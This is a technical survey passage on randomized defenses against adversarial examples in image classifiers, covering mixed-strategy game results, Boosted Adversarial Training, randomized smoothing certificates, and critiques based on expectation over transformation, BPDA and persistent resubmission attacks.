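The attacker in the example also has a reason to randomize. If he always moved cats to $+1$, the defender could switch to A and get every cat right. If he instead flips a coin for each cat, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. This is a mixed Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium in which neither side randomizes is called pure.

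### What the theorems prove

In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) asked whether any deterministic classifier could be the best possible against every attack. They studied problems with two labels, in which the attacker's payoff is the classifier's error rate minus $\lambda$ times a penalty for changing pictures, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The penalty is either the share of pictures he alters (the mass penalty) or the average distance he moves them (the norm penalty). Without a penalty, he might move every picture he can, even when this gains him nothing, and that can produce a trivial equilibrium.

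Pinot and colleagues prove in their first theorem that, under either penalty, the game has no pure Nash equilibrium. Suppose the classifier separates cats from dogs, and consider the strip on the cat side that lies close enough to the boundary to attack. An attacker penalized for changes moves the cats out of that strip and leaves the dogs where they are. The strip then contains only dogs, so the defender should relabel it "dog". But relabeling moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one. They conclude that adversarial training can never produce a perfect defense, since a different attack becomes optimal after each round.

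The second theorem tells the defender how to improve on any deterministic classifier $h_1$. Find the best attack on $h_1$, then find the classifier $h_2$ that does best against that attack. Under the mass penalty, a device that runs $h_1$ with probability $q$ and $h_2$ otherwise has a strictly lower penalized error than $h_1$ alone, provided that

$$\max(\lambda,\, 1-\lambda) < q < 1.$$

A similar result holds for the norm penalty. The theorem guarantees some improvement but not a large one. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the device has to run $h_1$ more than 90% of the time, and the improvement in the proof is always smaller than $\lambda$.

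Meunier and colleagues drop the penalty and let both sides randomize. Write $\mu$ for the defender's distribution over classifiers. Write $Q$ for the distribution of pictures after the attack, in which no picture has moved by more than $\epsilon$. They prove that

$$\inf_{\mu}\, \max_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\big] \;=\; \max_{Q}\, \inf_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\big],$$

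where $\theta$ comes from $\mu$ and $(x', y)$ from $Q$. On the left, the defender commits first and the attacker sees the whole mixture. On the right, the attacker commits first, without knowing which classifier he will face. Since the two sides are equal, an attacker gains nothing from studying the best possible mixture. That is attractive for a device whose weights will leak, as long as the attacker can't see or control the draw.

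The theorem requires only mild conditions on the loss, and ordinary classification error satisfies them for standard networks. An approximate equilibrium always exists, and an exact one exists when the defender mixes a fixed, finite set of models. But the theorem doesn't establish how low the error is at equilibrium or rule out a deterministic classifier that does as well. It also doesn't make the best mixture easy to find.

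### Boosted Adversarial Training

Pinot and colleagues turned their second theorem into a training method called Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT). The trainer produces a classifier by ordinary adversarial training, computes adversarial examples against it for the whole training set, and trains a second classifier on those examples with standard training. The device runs the first classifier with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, a split the researchers found by trying different values.

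The attack on the mixture used 100 steps of PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. Because the mixture has only two models with known probabilities, the attacker can compute the average over the draw exactly, so sampling noise couldn't have weakened the attack. On CIFAR-10, the mixture kept 0.55 accuracy under attack, compared with 0.42 for an adversarially trained network. Clean accuracy was 0.80 for the mixture and 0.83 for the single network. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy under attack rose from 0.26 to 0.40.

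Part of the 13-point gain comes from the choice of baseline. For the baseline, the researchers used the version of the classifier with the best clean accuracy, which scored 0.42 under attack. For the first classifier in the winning mixture, they used the version with the best accuracy under attack, which scored 0.46 by itself, according to the paper's appendix. The second classifier therefore added about 9 points.

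Even 9 points looks high. An attacker who ignored the second classifier would leave the first one right on 46% of pictures. If the second one never erred, the mixture would then score $0.8 \times 0.46 + 0.2 \approx 0.57$, and the attack on both brought it down only to 0.55. Yet the second classifier had no adversarial training of its own, and the ordinarily trained network in the same experiment fell to zero under PGD. If the second classifier is as fragile, the attacker should fool the first classifier on the 54% of pictures where he can and the second one on the rest. That would leave at most

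$$0.54 \times 0.2 + 0.46 \times 0.8 \approx 0.48,$$

which is only 2 points better than the first classifier alone.

Meunier and colleagues report a gain closer to that size. They trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10, attacking the current mixture at each step and adjusting the probability of using each network. For the final test, they adapted AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, to randomized classifiers and ran it for 100 steps with five restarts. Under this attack, the mixtures' accuracy was a little over 1 percentage point higher than that of standard adversarial training, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training a mixture of two networks took about four times as long as standard adversarial training, and training a mixture of four took about twelve times as long.

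## The case for noise that comes with a proof: randomized smoothing

BaRT's 36% accuracy and Boosted Adversarial Training's 55% were measured under particular attacks, and a better attack could lower either figure. Supporters of randomized smoothing think randomness should be trusted only when it comes with a proof that no attack within a certain radius of each picture can change the answer.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, argued for noise that comes with a proof after stronger attacks had broken most earlier defenses. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model provably labels correctly under any change up to a given size. Accuracy under attack can't fall below that share for changes of that size, even against attacks invented later.

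This kind of guarantee suits a model whose weights will leak, because the proof doesn't rely on hiding the network or the noise distribution. Even an attacker who knows both can't find an adversarial example inside the certified radius, because none exists there.

### From differential privacy to a radius

Lecuyer and colleagues took their proof from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a database without exposing any one person's record. It adds noise to a computation so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of results. A randomized computation $M$ has this property if, for any two databases $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

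$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \;\le\; e^{a}\,\Pr[M(d') \in S] + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are small numbers. (The privacy literature writes them as $\epsilon$ and $\delta$.)

Now treat a picture as the database and its pixels as the records. Instead of databases that differ in one record, consider pictures that differ by a perturbation of length at most $L$. The inequality then limits how far an attacker can lower the probability $p_A$ of the leading label, and how far he can raise the probability $p_B$ of its closest rival. The leading label stays ahead if

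$$p_A > e^{2a}\,p_B + (1 + e^{a})\,b.$$

PixelDP, which Lecuyer and colleagues built on this condition, adds noise to the picture or an early layer, runs the network many times, and averages the scores. If the noise in the picture is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the privacy property holds for perturbations up to $L = \sigma a / \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/b)}$, provided $a$ is at most 1.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the network gives one label on at least 90% of noisy runs, so no rival gets more than 10%. With the best choice of $a$ and $b$, the differential privacy formulas certify a radius of about 0.20. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that the same votes, from the same network and noise, certify a radius of 0.64. Li and colleagues had earlier used information theory to reach a value in between. Cohen and colleagues'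 radius is larger because their proof uses the exact shape of the Gaussian distribution, while differential privacy summarizes the noise in two numbers, $a$ and $b$.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Cohen and colleagues start from any classifier $f_\theta$, which they call the base classifier, and define a smoothed classifier $g$ that returns its most common answer under noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, p_c(x), \qquad p_c(x) = \Pr_\eta\big[f_\theta(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

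The noise $\eta$ adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in the picture. Although the noise is random, $g$ is deterministic because its answer is the winner of a vote over infinitely many noisy copies. A device can only estimate that winner from a finite number of copies.

Let $A$ be the most probable label at $x$. Suppose its probability is at least $\underline{p_A}$, and no other label has a probability above $\overline{p_B}$, where $\underline{p_A} \ge \overline{p_B}$. The theorem states that $g(x+\delta) = A$ for every perturbation with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$, where

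$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_B})\Big).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$. If we know only that the other classes share the remaining probability, then $\overline{p_B} = 1 - \underline{p_A}$ and the formula reduces to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$.

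With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ of 0.90, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 \approx 0.64$. An attacker limited to that radius could change one value in a picture by 0.64 of its full range, or every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 0.012. If the lower bound were 0.99, the radius would be 1.16, and if it were 0.60, only 0.13. If $\underline{p_A}$ is 0.90 and we also know that no other class gets more than 2% of the votes, the radius rises from 0.64 to 0.83.

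The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which can have any architecture and can even be random. The radius depends only on $\sigma$ and the vote shares. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that smoothing therefore works with any classifier without modification. Methods that prove robustness by tracing a perturbation through a network layer by layer depend on the architecture, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of none that worked on networks large enough for ImageNet.

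### Why the radius holds

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 picture has a typical length of about 28, over 40 times the radius of 0.64. Nearly all of this noise is perpendicular to the perturbation $\delta$, so it does not simply drown $\delta$ out. The proof depends on the noise along the direction of $\delta$, where the standard deviation is only 0.5.

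Take the case with two labels. The defender knows only that the base classifier answers $A$ on at least 90% of noisy copies of $x$. Imagine that an opponent gets to design the base classifier, subject to that one condition, and wants $A$ to lose as many votes as possible when the picture moves from $x$ to $x+\delta$. He should assign $A$ to the noisy pictures that the move makes rarer. For a noisy picture $z$, the probability density after the move divided by the density before it is

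$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. So the opponent's best design is a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with $A$ on the side the picture is moving away from. This is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result that the best test for telling two distributions apart compares their density ratio with a threshold.

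To give $A$ exactly 90% of the votes at $x$, the opponent must put the boundary 1.28 standard deviations from $x$. Moving the picture by $\delta$ brings it $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ standard deviations closer to the boundary, so the share of votes for $A$ falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves $A$ with at least 75% of the votes, and one of length 0.6 leaves at least 53%. At 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, and beyond that $A$ may lose. With more than two labels, the same argument shows that a rival's share is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_B}) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. Setting this equal to the lower bound on $A$'s share and solving for $\|\delta\|_2$ gives $R$.

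The opponent's design also shows why nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about the model. For any perturbation $\delta$ longer than $R$, some base classifier with a flat boundary produces exactly the observed vote shares at $x$, but its smoothed version gives a different label at $x+\delta$. Someone who sees only the votes can't rule out that the model is this classifier.

For a particular network, the true safe distance may be much larger than $R$. Cohen and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional base classifier that gives one label in a middle interval and another everywhere else. Its smoothed version gives the same label at every point, so no perturbation can change the answer, yet the certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero. Proving a larger radius would require information about the network itself.

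*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof. It shows that $\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))$ changes by at most $r/\sigma$ when the picture moves a distance $r$. The leader's value can therefore fall by at most $r/\sigma$ and the rival's can rise by at most $r/\sigma$, so the two can't meet before $r = R$.

A large $\sigma$ allows large certified radii but makes pictures harder to recognize, so the best noise level differs from one picture to the next. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) used the shorter, more flexible proof to show that $\sigma$ can depend on the picture, as long as it stays constant throughout the certified ball. They train one smoothed model to choose $\sigma$ and another to choose the label. The combined certificate uses the smaller of the two models' certified radii.

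### How a device predicts and certifies

No one can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use one procedure to predict a label and a more demanding one to certify a radius.

To predict, the device takes a vote over $n$ noisy copies of the picture and tests whether the top two labels could be equally likely under the noise. If the leader has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up has $n_B$, the test computes the probability of a split at least that uneven if each of the $n_A + n_B$ votes were a fair coin toss. The device returns the leader if that probability is at most $\alpha$, and otherwise abstains. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and 100 votes divided between two labels, the leader needs at least 67. The chance that the device returns a label other than $g(x)$ is at most $\alpha$.

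To certify a radius, the device takes these steps:

1. It classifies a small pilot sample of noisy copies, typically 100, and notes the most common label, $A$.
2. It draws a new and much larger sample, typically 100,000 copies, and counts the number $k$ that the base classifier labels $A$.
3. It computes a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ on the true probability of $A$, using the Clopper–Pearson method. The bound is the value of $p$ at which a count of $k$ or more would have a probability of exactly $\alpha$.
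4. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above 1/2, it returns $A$ with the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise it abstains.

The main sample has to be new because the pilot's winning class may have led partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would overstate $p_A$. The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for any sample size because it uses the exact binomial distribution. Its closed form is a quantile of the beta distribution, $\underline{p_A} = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(\alpha;\, k,\, n-k+1)$ (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*).

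Suppose 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get label $A$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the lower bound is about 0.900, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ the device returns a radius of 0.64. With only 100 copies, it would need 99 votes for $A$ to reach the same bound. Even a unanimous vote gives a finite radius, because 100,000 matching answers don't prove that $p_A$ is 1.

With $\alpha = 0.001$, there is at most one chance in a thousand that an unlucky sample leads the procedure to certify a radius within which $g$ can change its answer. Otherwise, the certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, however clever the attack.

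However, the certificate applies to $g$, which the device only estimates. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can exploit the difference. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.6 might leave $A$ with only 53% of the votes. The smoothed classifier still answers $A$, but a device that takes 100 votes will nearly always abstain. The designer of a spam filter or a lock therefore has to decide what happens when the model abstains. An attacker who can resubmit a nearly tied picture thousands of times should also eventually get a wrong label. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading class keeps a comfortable margin.

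The formula also requires the device to count every noisy copy. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies systems that discard some copies before the vote, for example those on which the network has low confidence. Suppose the filter discards nine copies out of ten, and $A$ wins 90% of the rest. The formula should use 0.09, the fraction of all copies that the base classifier labeled $A$ and the filter kept, rather than 0.90. The proof applies to the smaller number because moving the picture also changes how many copies survive the filter.

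They give a one-dimensional example with $\sigma = 1$ in which the filter keeps only answers with more than 90% confidence. The naive calculation certifies a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at a distance of 0.10. Dividing each label's votes by the total number of copies, including the discarded ones, gives a radius of exactly 0.10. They also found label changes inside naively computed radii for AuditVotes, a published system with a confidence filter. The noise also has to be Gaussian. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) showed in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that tampering with the random number generator can produce false certificates.

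### Training a base classifier that tolerates noise

The theorem gives a useful radius only if the base classifier recognizes noisy pictures. Networks trained without noise usually don't, because typical noise makes a picture unlike anything in the training set. In *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020), smoothing an ordinary CIFAR-10 network reduced its accuracy on clean pictures to about 10%, no better than guessing.

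Lecuyer and colleagues had already found that training PixelDP without noise left almost no certified accuracy. The standard remedy is to train with noise, and Cohen and colleagues used the same $\sigma$ in training as in the vote. This raises $p_A$, which increases the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues describe this as turning the unsolved problem of adversarial robustness into ordinary supervised learning. Clean accuracy falls as $\sigma$ grows, though high-resolution images can tolerate more noise because their neighboring pixels are similar.

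**Adversarial training of the smoothed model.** Salman and colleagues improved on noise training in their 2019 work by attacking the smoothed classifier during training. Let $F_y(x)$ be the base network's confidence in the correct label $y$. Their attack, SmoothAdv, looks for a perturbed picture $x'$ within the budget that maximizes

$$-\log\, \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[F_y(x'+\eta)\big] \qquad\text{rather than}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[-\log F_y(x'+\eta)\big].$$

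The left-hand expression averages the confidence over the noise and then takes the logarithm, while the right-hand one averages the losses, so different perturbations can maximize them. Suppose there are two labels and two noisy copies, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first leaves the network's confidence in the correct label at 0.9 on one copy and 0.001 on the other, and the second leaves it at 0.4 on both. The first has the higher average loss because of the extreme error on one copy, but it makes only one of the two votes wrong, so the result is a tie. The second makes both votes wrong, and SmoothAdv selects it. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacking the average loss and found it ineffective.

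For each training picture, the trainer draws one to eight noise samples, runs PGD on the SmoothAdv loss averaged over them, and trains the network on the resulting adversarial picture with the same noise added. The certification procedure doesn't change. This training provides no guarantee by itself, but it widens the margin by which the top class wins the base classifier's votes, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at a radius of 0.5. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier did noticeably worse because it doesn't prepare the network for noisy pictures.

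**Denoising in front of an ordinary model.** Salman and colleagues' 2020 method puts a denoiser $D$ in front of an existing classifier, which stays unchanged. The device adds noise to the input, removes as much of it as it can, and classifies the result. The theorem allows any base classifier, so it applies to the combination $f_\theta(D(x+\eta))$. The reconstruction methods of Guo and colleagues are similar, but they had to remove the attacker's perturbation, which the attacker can adapt to the defense. This denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the device added, because the proof bounds the effect of the perturbation.

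On CIFAR-10, training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's answer worked better than training it to reproduce the clean picture. The better method needs gradients from the classifier. A defender who can't get them, as with a commercial online service, can train the denoiser on substitute networks. At a radius of 0.25, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 7% without a denoiser, 45% with one trained on substitutes, and 56% with one trained on the classifier itself. A network trained on noise from the start reached 59%.

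Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided training a denoiser at all. They used a diffusion model, a picture generator that learns to recover a clean picture $x$ from a mixture of the form $\sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\eta'$, where $\eta'$ is standard Gaussian noise and $a_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows. To make a smoothed picture fit this form, the device scales $x+\eta$ by $\sqrt{a_t}$ and chooses the step at which

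$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-a_t}{a_t}.$$

Diffusion models use pixel values from $-1$ to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1, so noise of 0.5 becomes noise of 1.0, and the matching step has $a_t = 0.5$.

A diffusion model generates a picture through hundreds of small denoising steps. Carlini and colleagues run only one step and take the model's best guess at the clean picture, which is faster and gave more accurate labels. They suggest that extra steps can only destroy information about the original, since each adds a little new noise and the model then has to invent details. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise attributes the mismatch between denoised and clean pictures after many steps to accumulating errors.

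With this method, Carlini and colleagues certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. Part of that gain probably comes from the classifier, which was much stronger than those in earlier work and had extra training data. The denoiser and classifier together have 857 million parameters, which is a lot for a phone. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) adapts a pretrained classifier to noise instead of using a denoiser. It does this by parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of parameters.

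Lin and colleagues try to remove the need for noise training. They run the network once on the clean picture, use a linear approximation to predict how noise would change its outputs, and sample votes from the predicted distribution. They report that the method preserves the formal guarantee, but the votes come from an approximation of the network, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers the real network only if the approximation doesn't overstate $p_A$.

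## The case against randomness

Randomized smoothing comes with a proof of robustness, but the evidence for the other random defenses is that certain attacks failed. Critics think most of those attacks failed because the researchers ran them badly. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from one 2018 conference whose designers claimed robustness without a proof. They found that seven, including Xie's resizing, Guo's transformations and Dhillon's pruning, worked mainly by making the attacker's gradients unreliable, and they broke six of the seven completely and one partly. On this view, randomness without a proof makes attacks harder to run correctly, but the gain in robustness disappears once they are.

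### How a defense spoils the gradient

Athalye and colleagues call gradients that PGD can't use obfuscated gradients, and trace them to three causes.

Randomness at inference makes gradients stochastic. A gradient computed from one run is specific to that run's random draw, and the device will use a different draw on the next run.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. For example, if a device rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the derivative the attacker computes is zero almost everywhere. Numerical instability can also make gradients unusable. The rescaling in stochastic activation pruning sometimes divided by numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients explode until Athalye and colleagues corrected for it.

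Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long computations, such as a loop that cleans a picture many times before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a factor for each pass. After 100 passes, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, and 1.1 enlarges it about 14,000 times. The attacker can sometimes avoid the loop by finding a differentiable function $h(z)$ that produces only pictures the loop leaves unchanged, then searching over $z$.

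Athalye and colleagues describe how attacks should normally behave, and a researcher should be suspicious when they don't. An attacker with the weights should never do worse than one without them, since he can use all the same attacks. Many small steps should beat one large step, and random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that PGD misses. With no limit on the perturbation, every attack should succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole picture. In Dhillon's results, the attack that ignored the pruning did the most damage, which is a similar warning sign.

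### Averaging over the draws

The remedy for stochastic gradients came from research on physical objects. Early adversarial examples often stopped working when photographed from a new angle or in different light. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed this by optimizing each perturbation over a distribution of views, a method they named expectation over transformation (EOT). They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times. The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, mislabeled it as something else in 16, and labeled it correctly in 2.

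They also altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time and the correct one 0.9% of the time. A defender who randomly transforms the input gives the attacker the same problem as a moving camera, except that the attacker can read the exact distribution of transformations in the defender's code. However, the attack only penalized large perturbations and set no fixed limit on their size, and a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation. Random transformations might therefore still stop an attacker who has to keep perturbations below a fixed size.

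The mathematics is short. The attacker wants to raise the average loss over the draws $r$:

$$L(x) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\ell(f_\theta(x, r), y)\big] = \sum_r \Pr(r)\,\ell(f_\theta(x, r), y).$$

The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so

$$\nabla_x L(x) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x, r), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x, r_j), y).$$

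For continuous noise, the sum becomes an integral, and the exchange still holds under mild smoothness conditions. At each PGD step, the attacker makes $m$ fresh draws, computes a gradient for each, and steps along their average. He doesn't need to know which draw the device will make.

The derivation assumes that the probabilities don't depend on $x$. This is false for stochastic activation pruning, which is more likely to keep large activations, so the average gradient leaves out a term. Athalye and colleagues found that averaging ten runs still gave a useful gradient.

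Suppose a defense chooses at random between two equally likely transformations, and the gradient of the loss with respect to one pixel value is $+3$ under the first and $-1$ under the second. The average gradient is $+1$, so raising the value raises the average loss. But an attacker who samples one transformation per step gets $-1$ half the time and lowers the value instead. Since PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, its upward and downward steps are the same size, and on average the attacker makes no progress.

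A single draw in this example has a standard deviation of 2, so the average of $m$ draws has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.63 for 10 draws and 0.2 for 100. The average has the wrong sign about 5% of the time with 10 draws and 0.3% with 30. In general, if the average gradient is $\mu$ and a single draw has standard deviation $s$, the attacker needs well over $(s/\mu)^2$ draws. A real picture has thousands of such values, but a wrong sign does little harm to the attack where $\mu$ is close to zero, because changing that value barely affects the loss.

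*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) found that attackers can often skip the explicit averaging. If PGD takes many small steps, each with a fresh random draw, the steps themselves average out much of the noise. This wouldn't work in the two-transformation example, where the sign function discards the difference between 3 and 1 before the steps add up.

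### How many draws are enough

Researchers often test random defenses with ten draws or fewer. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used ten because its pilot tests showed no significant gain beyond that. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), five draws made an attack much stronger than one did, while ten added little. But *DRIFT* (2025) reports that under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, going from 5 draws to 20 lowered a random defense's accuracy by about 19 percentage points, with 6.3 of those points lost between 10 draws and 20. A test with five draws would have overstated the defense's robustness by at least that total.

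Repeating a bad attack doesn't fix it, so *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) advises researchers to average the gradient over $n$ runs at each step instead of averaging the results of $n$ failed attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) suggests first fixing the random draw at one value and checking that the attack succeeds. If it fails even then, the attack has some other fault. The paper also recommends gradient-free attacks as a check for obfuscation, but observed that randomized models were the most common kind to defeat those attacks too, so randomness disables one of the tests that would reveal a weak evaluation.

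Averaging does require more computation from the attacker. An attack with 100 steps and 30 draws per step needs 3,000 gradient computations per picture. Raff and colleagues counted this extra computation as security and compared it to cryptography. Athalye and colleagues reject that reasoning, arguing that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. The comparison with cryptography is also weak because the attacker's work grows only in proportion to the number of draws, whereas each extra bit in a well-designed key doubles the work needed to break it.

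Defenders can still try to make $s/\mu$ very large. *Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) points out that averaging reduces the variance of an attacker's estimates only in proportion to the number of samples. But this calculation applies to attackers who send queries and see noisy scores, and an attacker with the weights can compute the scores without the noise. Against that attacker, Park and colleagues use randomness only in training and turn it off at inference.

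### Attacking steps that have no gradient

EOT doesn't help with the device that rounds pixels, since the average of many zero gradients is still zero. For such steps, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker uses the real rounding step on the forward pass, which produces the network's answer, but replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, which produces the gradient.

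Many defenses transform a picture into one that looks much the same, so $t(x) \approx x$. The simplest stand-in is then the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The attacker computes the gradient at the transformed picture and applies it to the original:

$$\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(t(x)), y) \;\approx\; \nabla_{\hat x}\, \ell(f_\theta(\hat x), y)\,\Big|_{\hat x = t(x)}.$$

Each BPDA step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. Using the stand-in on both passes is much less effective, because the attack then targets a network that the device doesn't run.

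Guo's image quilting is both random and non-differentiable, so the attacker needs both methods. He makes $m$ random transformed copies $\hat x_1, \dots, \hat x_m$ and steps along

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_{\hat x_j}\, \ell\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f_\theta(\hat x_k),\; y\Big).$$

This version, from *Stochastic Security* (2020), raises the loss computed on the averaged scores instead of the average of the runs' separate losses, so it suits a device that averages several runs before answering.

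Neither EOT nor BPDA guarantees a successful attack. If no perturbation within the budget fools most of the draws, even a perfect gradient estimate won't find one. But the two methods do test the mixed-strategy argument fairly, which many early evaluations did not.

### Attackers who keep trying

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) that randomness can make a defense less secure even when researchers have measured its robustness correctly. Their attacker resubmits the same altered picture, as a spammer resends a message. If the picture fools the defense on 10% of random draws, the attacker has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. They call this the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

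They compare the device with a deterministic version that makes one random draw in advance and uses it forever. Let $p$ be the probability that the randomized device labels a given input correctly. Averaged over many inputs, both versions are equally accurate on the first try. The randomized device is right on all $N$ tries with probability $p^N$, while the deterministic one repeats its first answer. The comparison holds only on average. The altered picture above has a 10% chance of fooling the frozen draw, and if it does, it works every time.

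Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture and grouped the answers into votes, as randomized smoothing does. The attacker resubmitted the same picture without optimizing anything. As the number of tries grew, the share of pictures that the randomized version got right every time fell, while the deterministic version's accuracy stayed constant. The share fell even with 100 copies per vote, because the vote on some pictures is nearly tied.

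Sitawarin and colleagues note that accuracy would be strictly lower if a single error counted as a successful attack, but their threat model excludes attackers who need only one error. Athalye and colleagues sometimes used the opposite standard, counting an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

### Taking the randomness out

Lucas and colleagues also asked whether randomness contributes anything against PGD. They took three random defenses, reset the random seed before every prediction so that the noise was always the same, and attacked both versions on CIFAR-10:

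- **Randomized smoothing.** With about five or more noisy copies per vote, the two versions were equally robust.
- **EBM-Def.** This defense adds noise to a picture and then refines it with a model of what real pictures look like. The two versions were nearly identical.
- **DiffPure.** This defense adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model. The random version kept 88% accuracy and the deterministic version 67%. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and cycling through three matched the random version.

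The case against randomness is that the robustness of these defenses comes mostly from voting or denoising, which don't need fresh randomness. However, smoothing loses its certificate when made deterministic, because known, fixed noise is no longer a valid random sample.

Much of the 21-point gap that makes DiffPure look like an exception may be a failure of the attack, which would strengthen Lucas and colleagues' case. An attacker facing the version with three noise patterns could ignore two of them and attack the third, which should bring accuracy under that pattern down to about 67%. For overall accuracy to stay at 88%, DiffPure would have to be right about 98.5% of the time under the other two. An ordinary network gets only about 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right, so the attack on the three-pattern version was probably weaker than it should have been.

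Determinism also allows a brute-force check called Subspace Grid-sweep. The evaluator picks between one and six directions in the space of images, tests a grid of points along them within the perturbation budget, and then runs PGD restricted to the same directions. If the grid finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading. A deterministic model needs only one run per point, while a random one would need many.

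They tried this on an undefended network and on one defended by k-Winners-Take-All, which passes on only the largest activations in each layer. This defense is deterministic, and other researchers had already shown that it obfuscates gradients. On the undefended network, PGD with 20 restarts found an adversarial example for every picture on which any method could fool the network. On the defended network, it found one for 91% of such pictures, compared with 95% for the grid. The method can expose a bad attack, but it can't establish that a model is robust, because it searches only six directions in a space with 3,072 dimensions.

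### How defenders reply

A defender can limit the number of tries, whereas Lucas and colleagues assume that attempts take little effort and carry no risk. In the example, locking the attacker out after five failures lowers the chance of success from 65% to 41%. A service can also block a sender who keeps resubmitting. Such limits work less well against attackers who divide the attempts among themselves.

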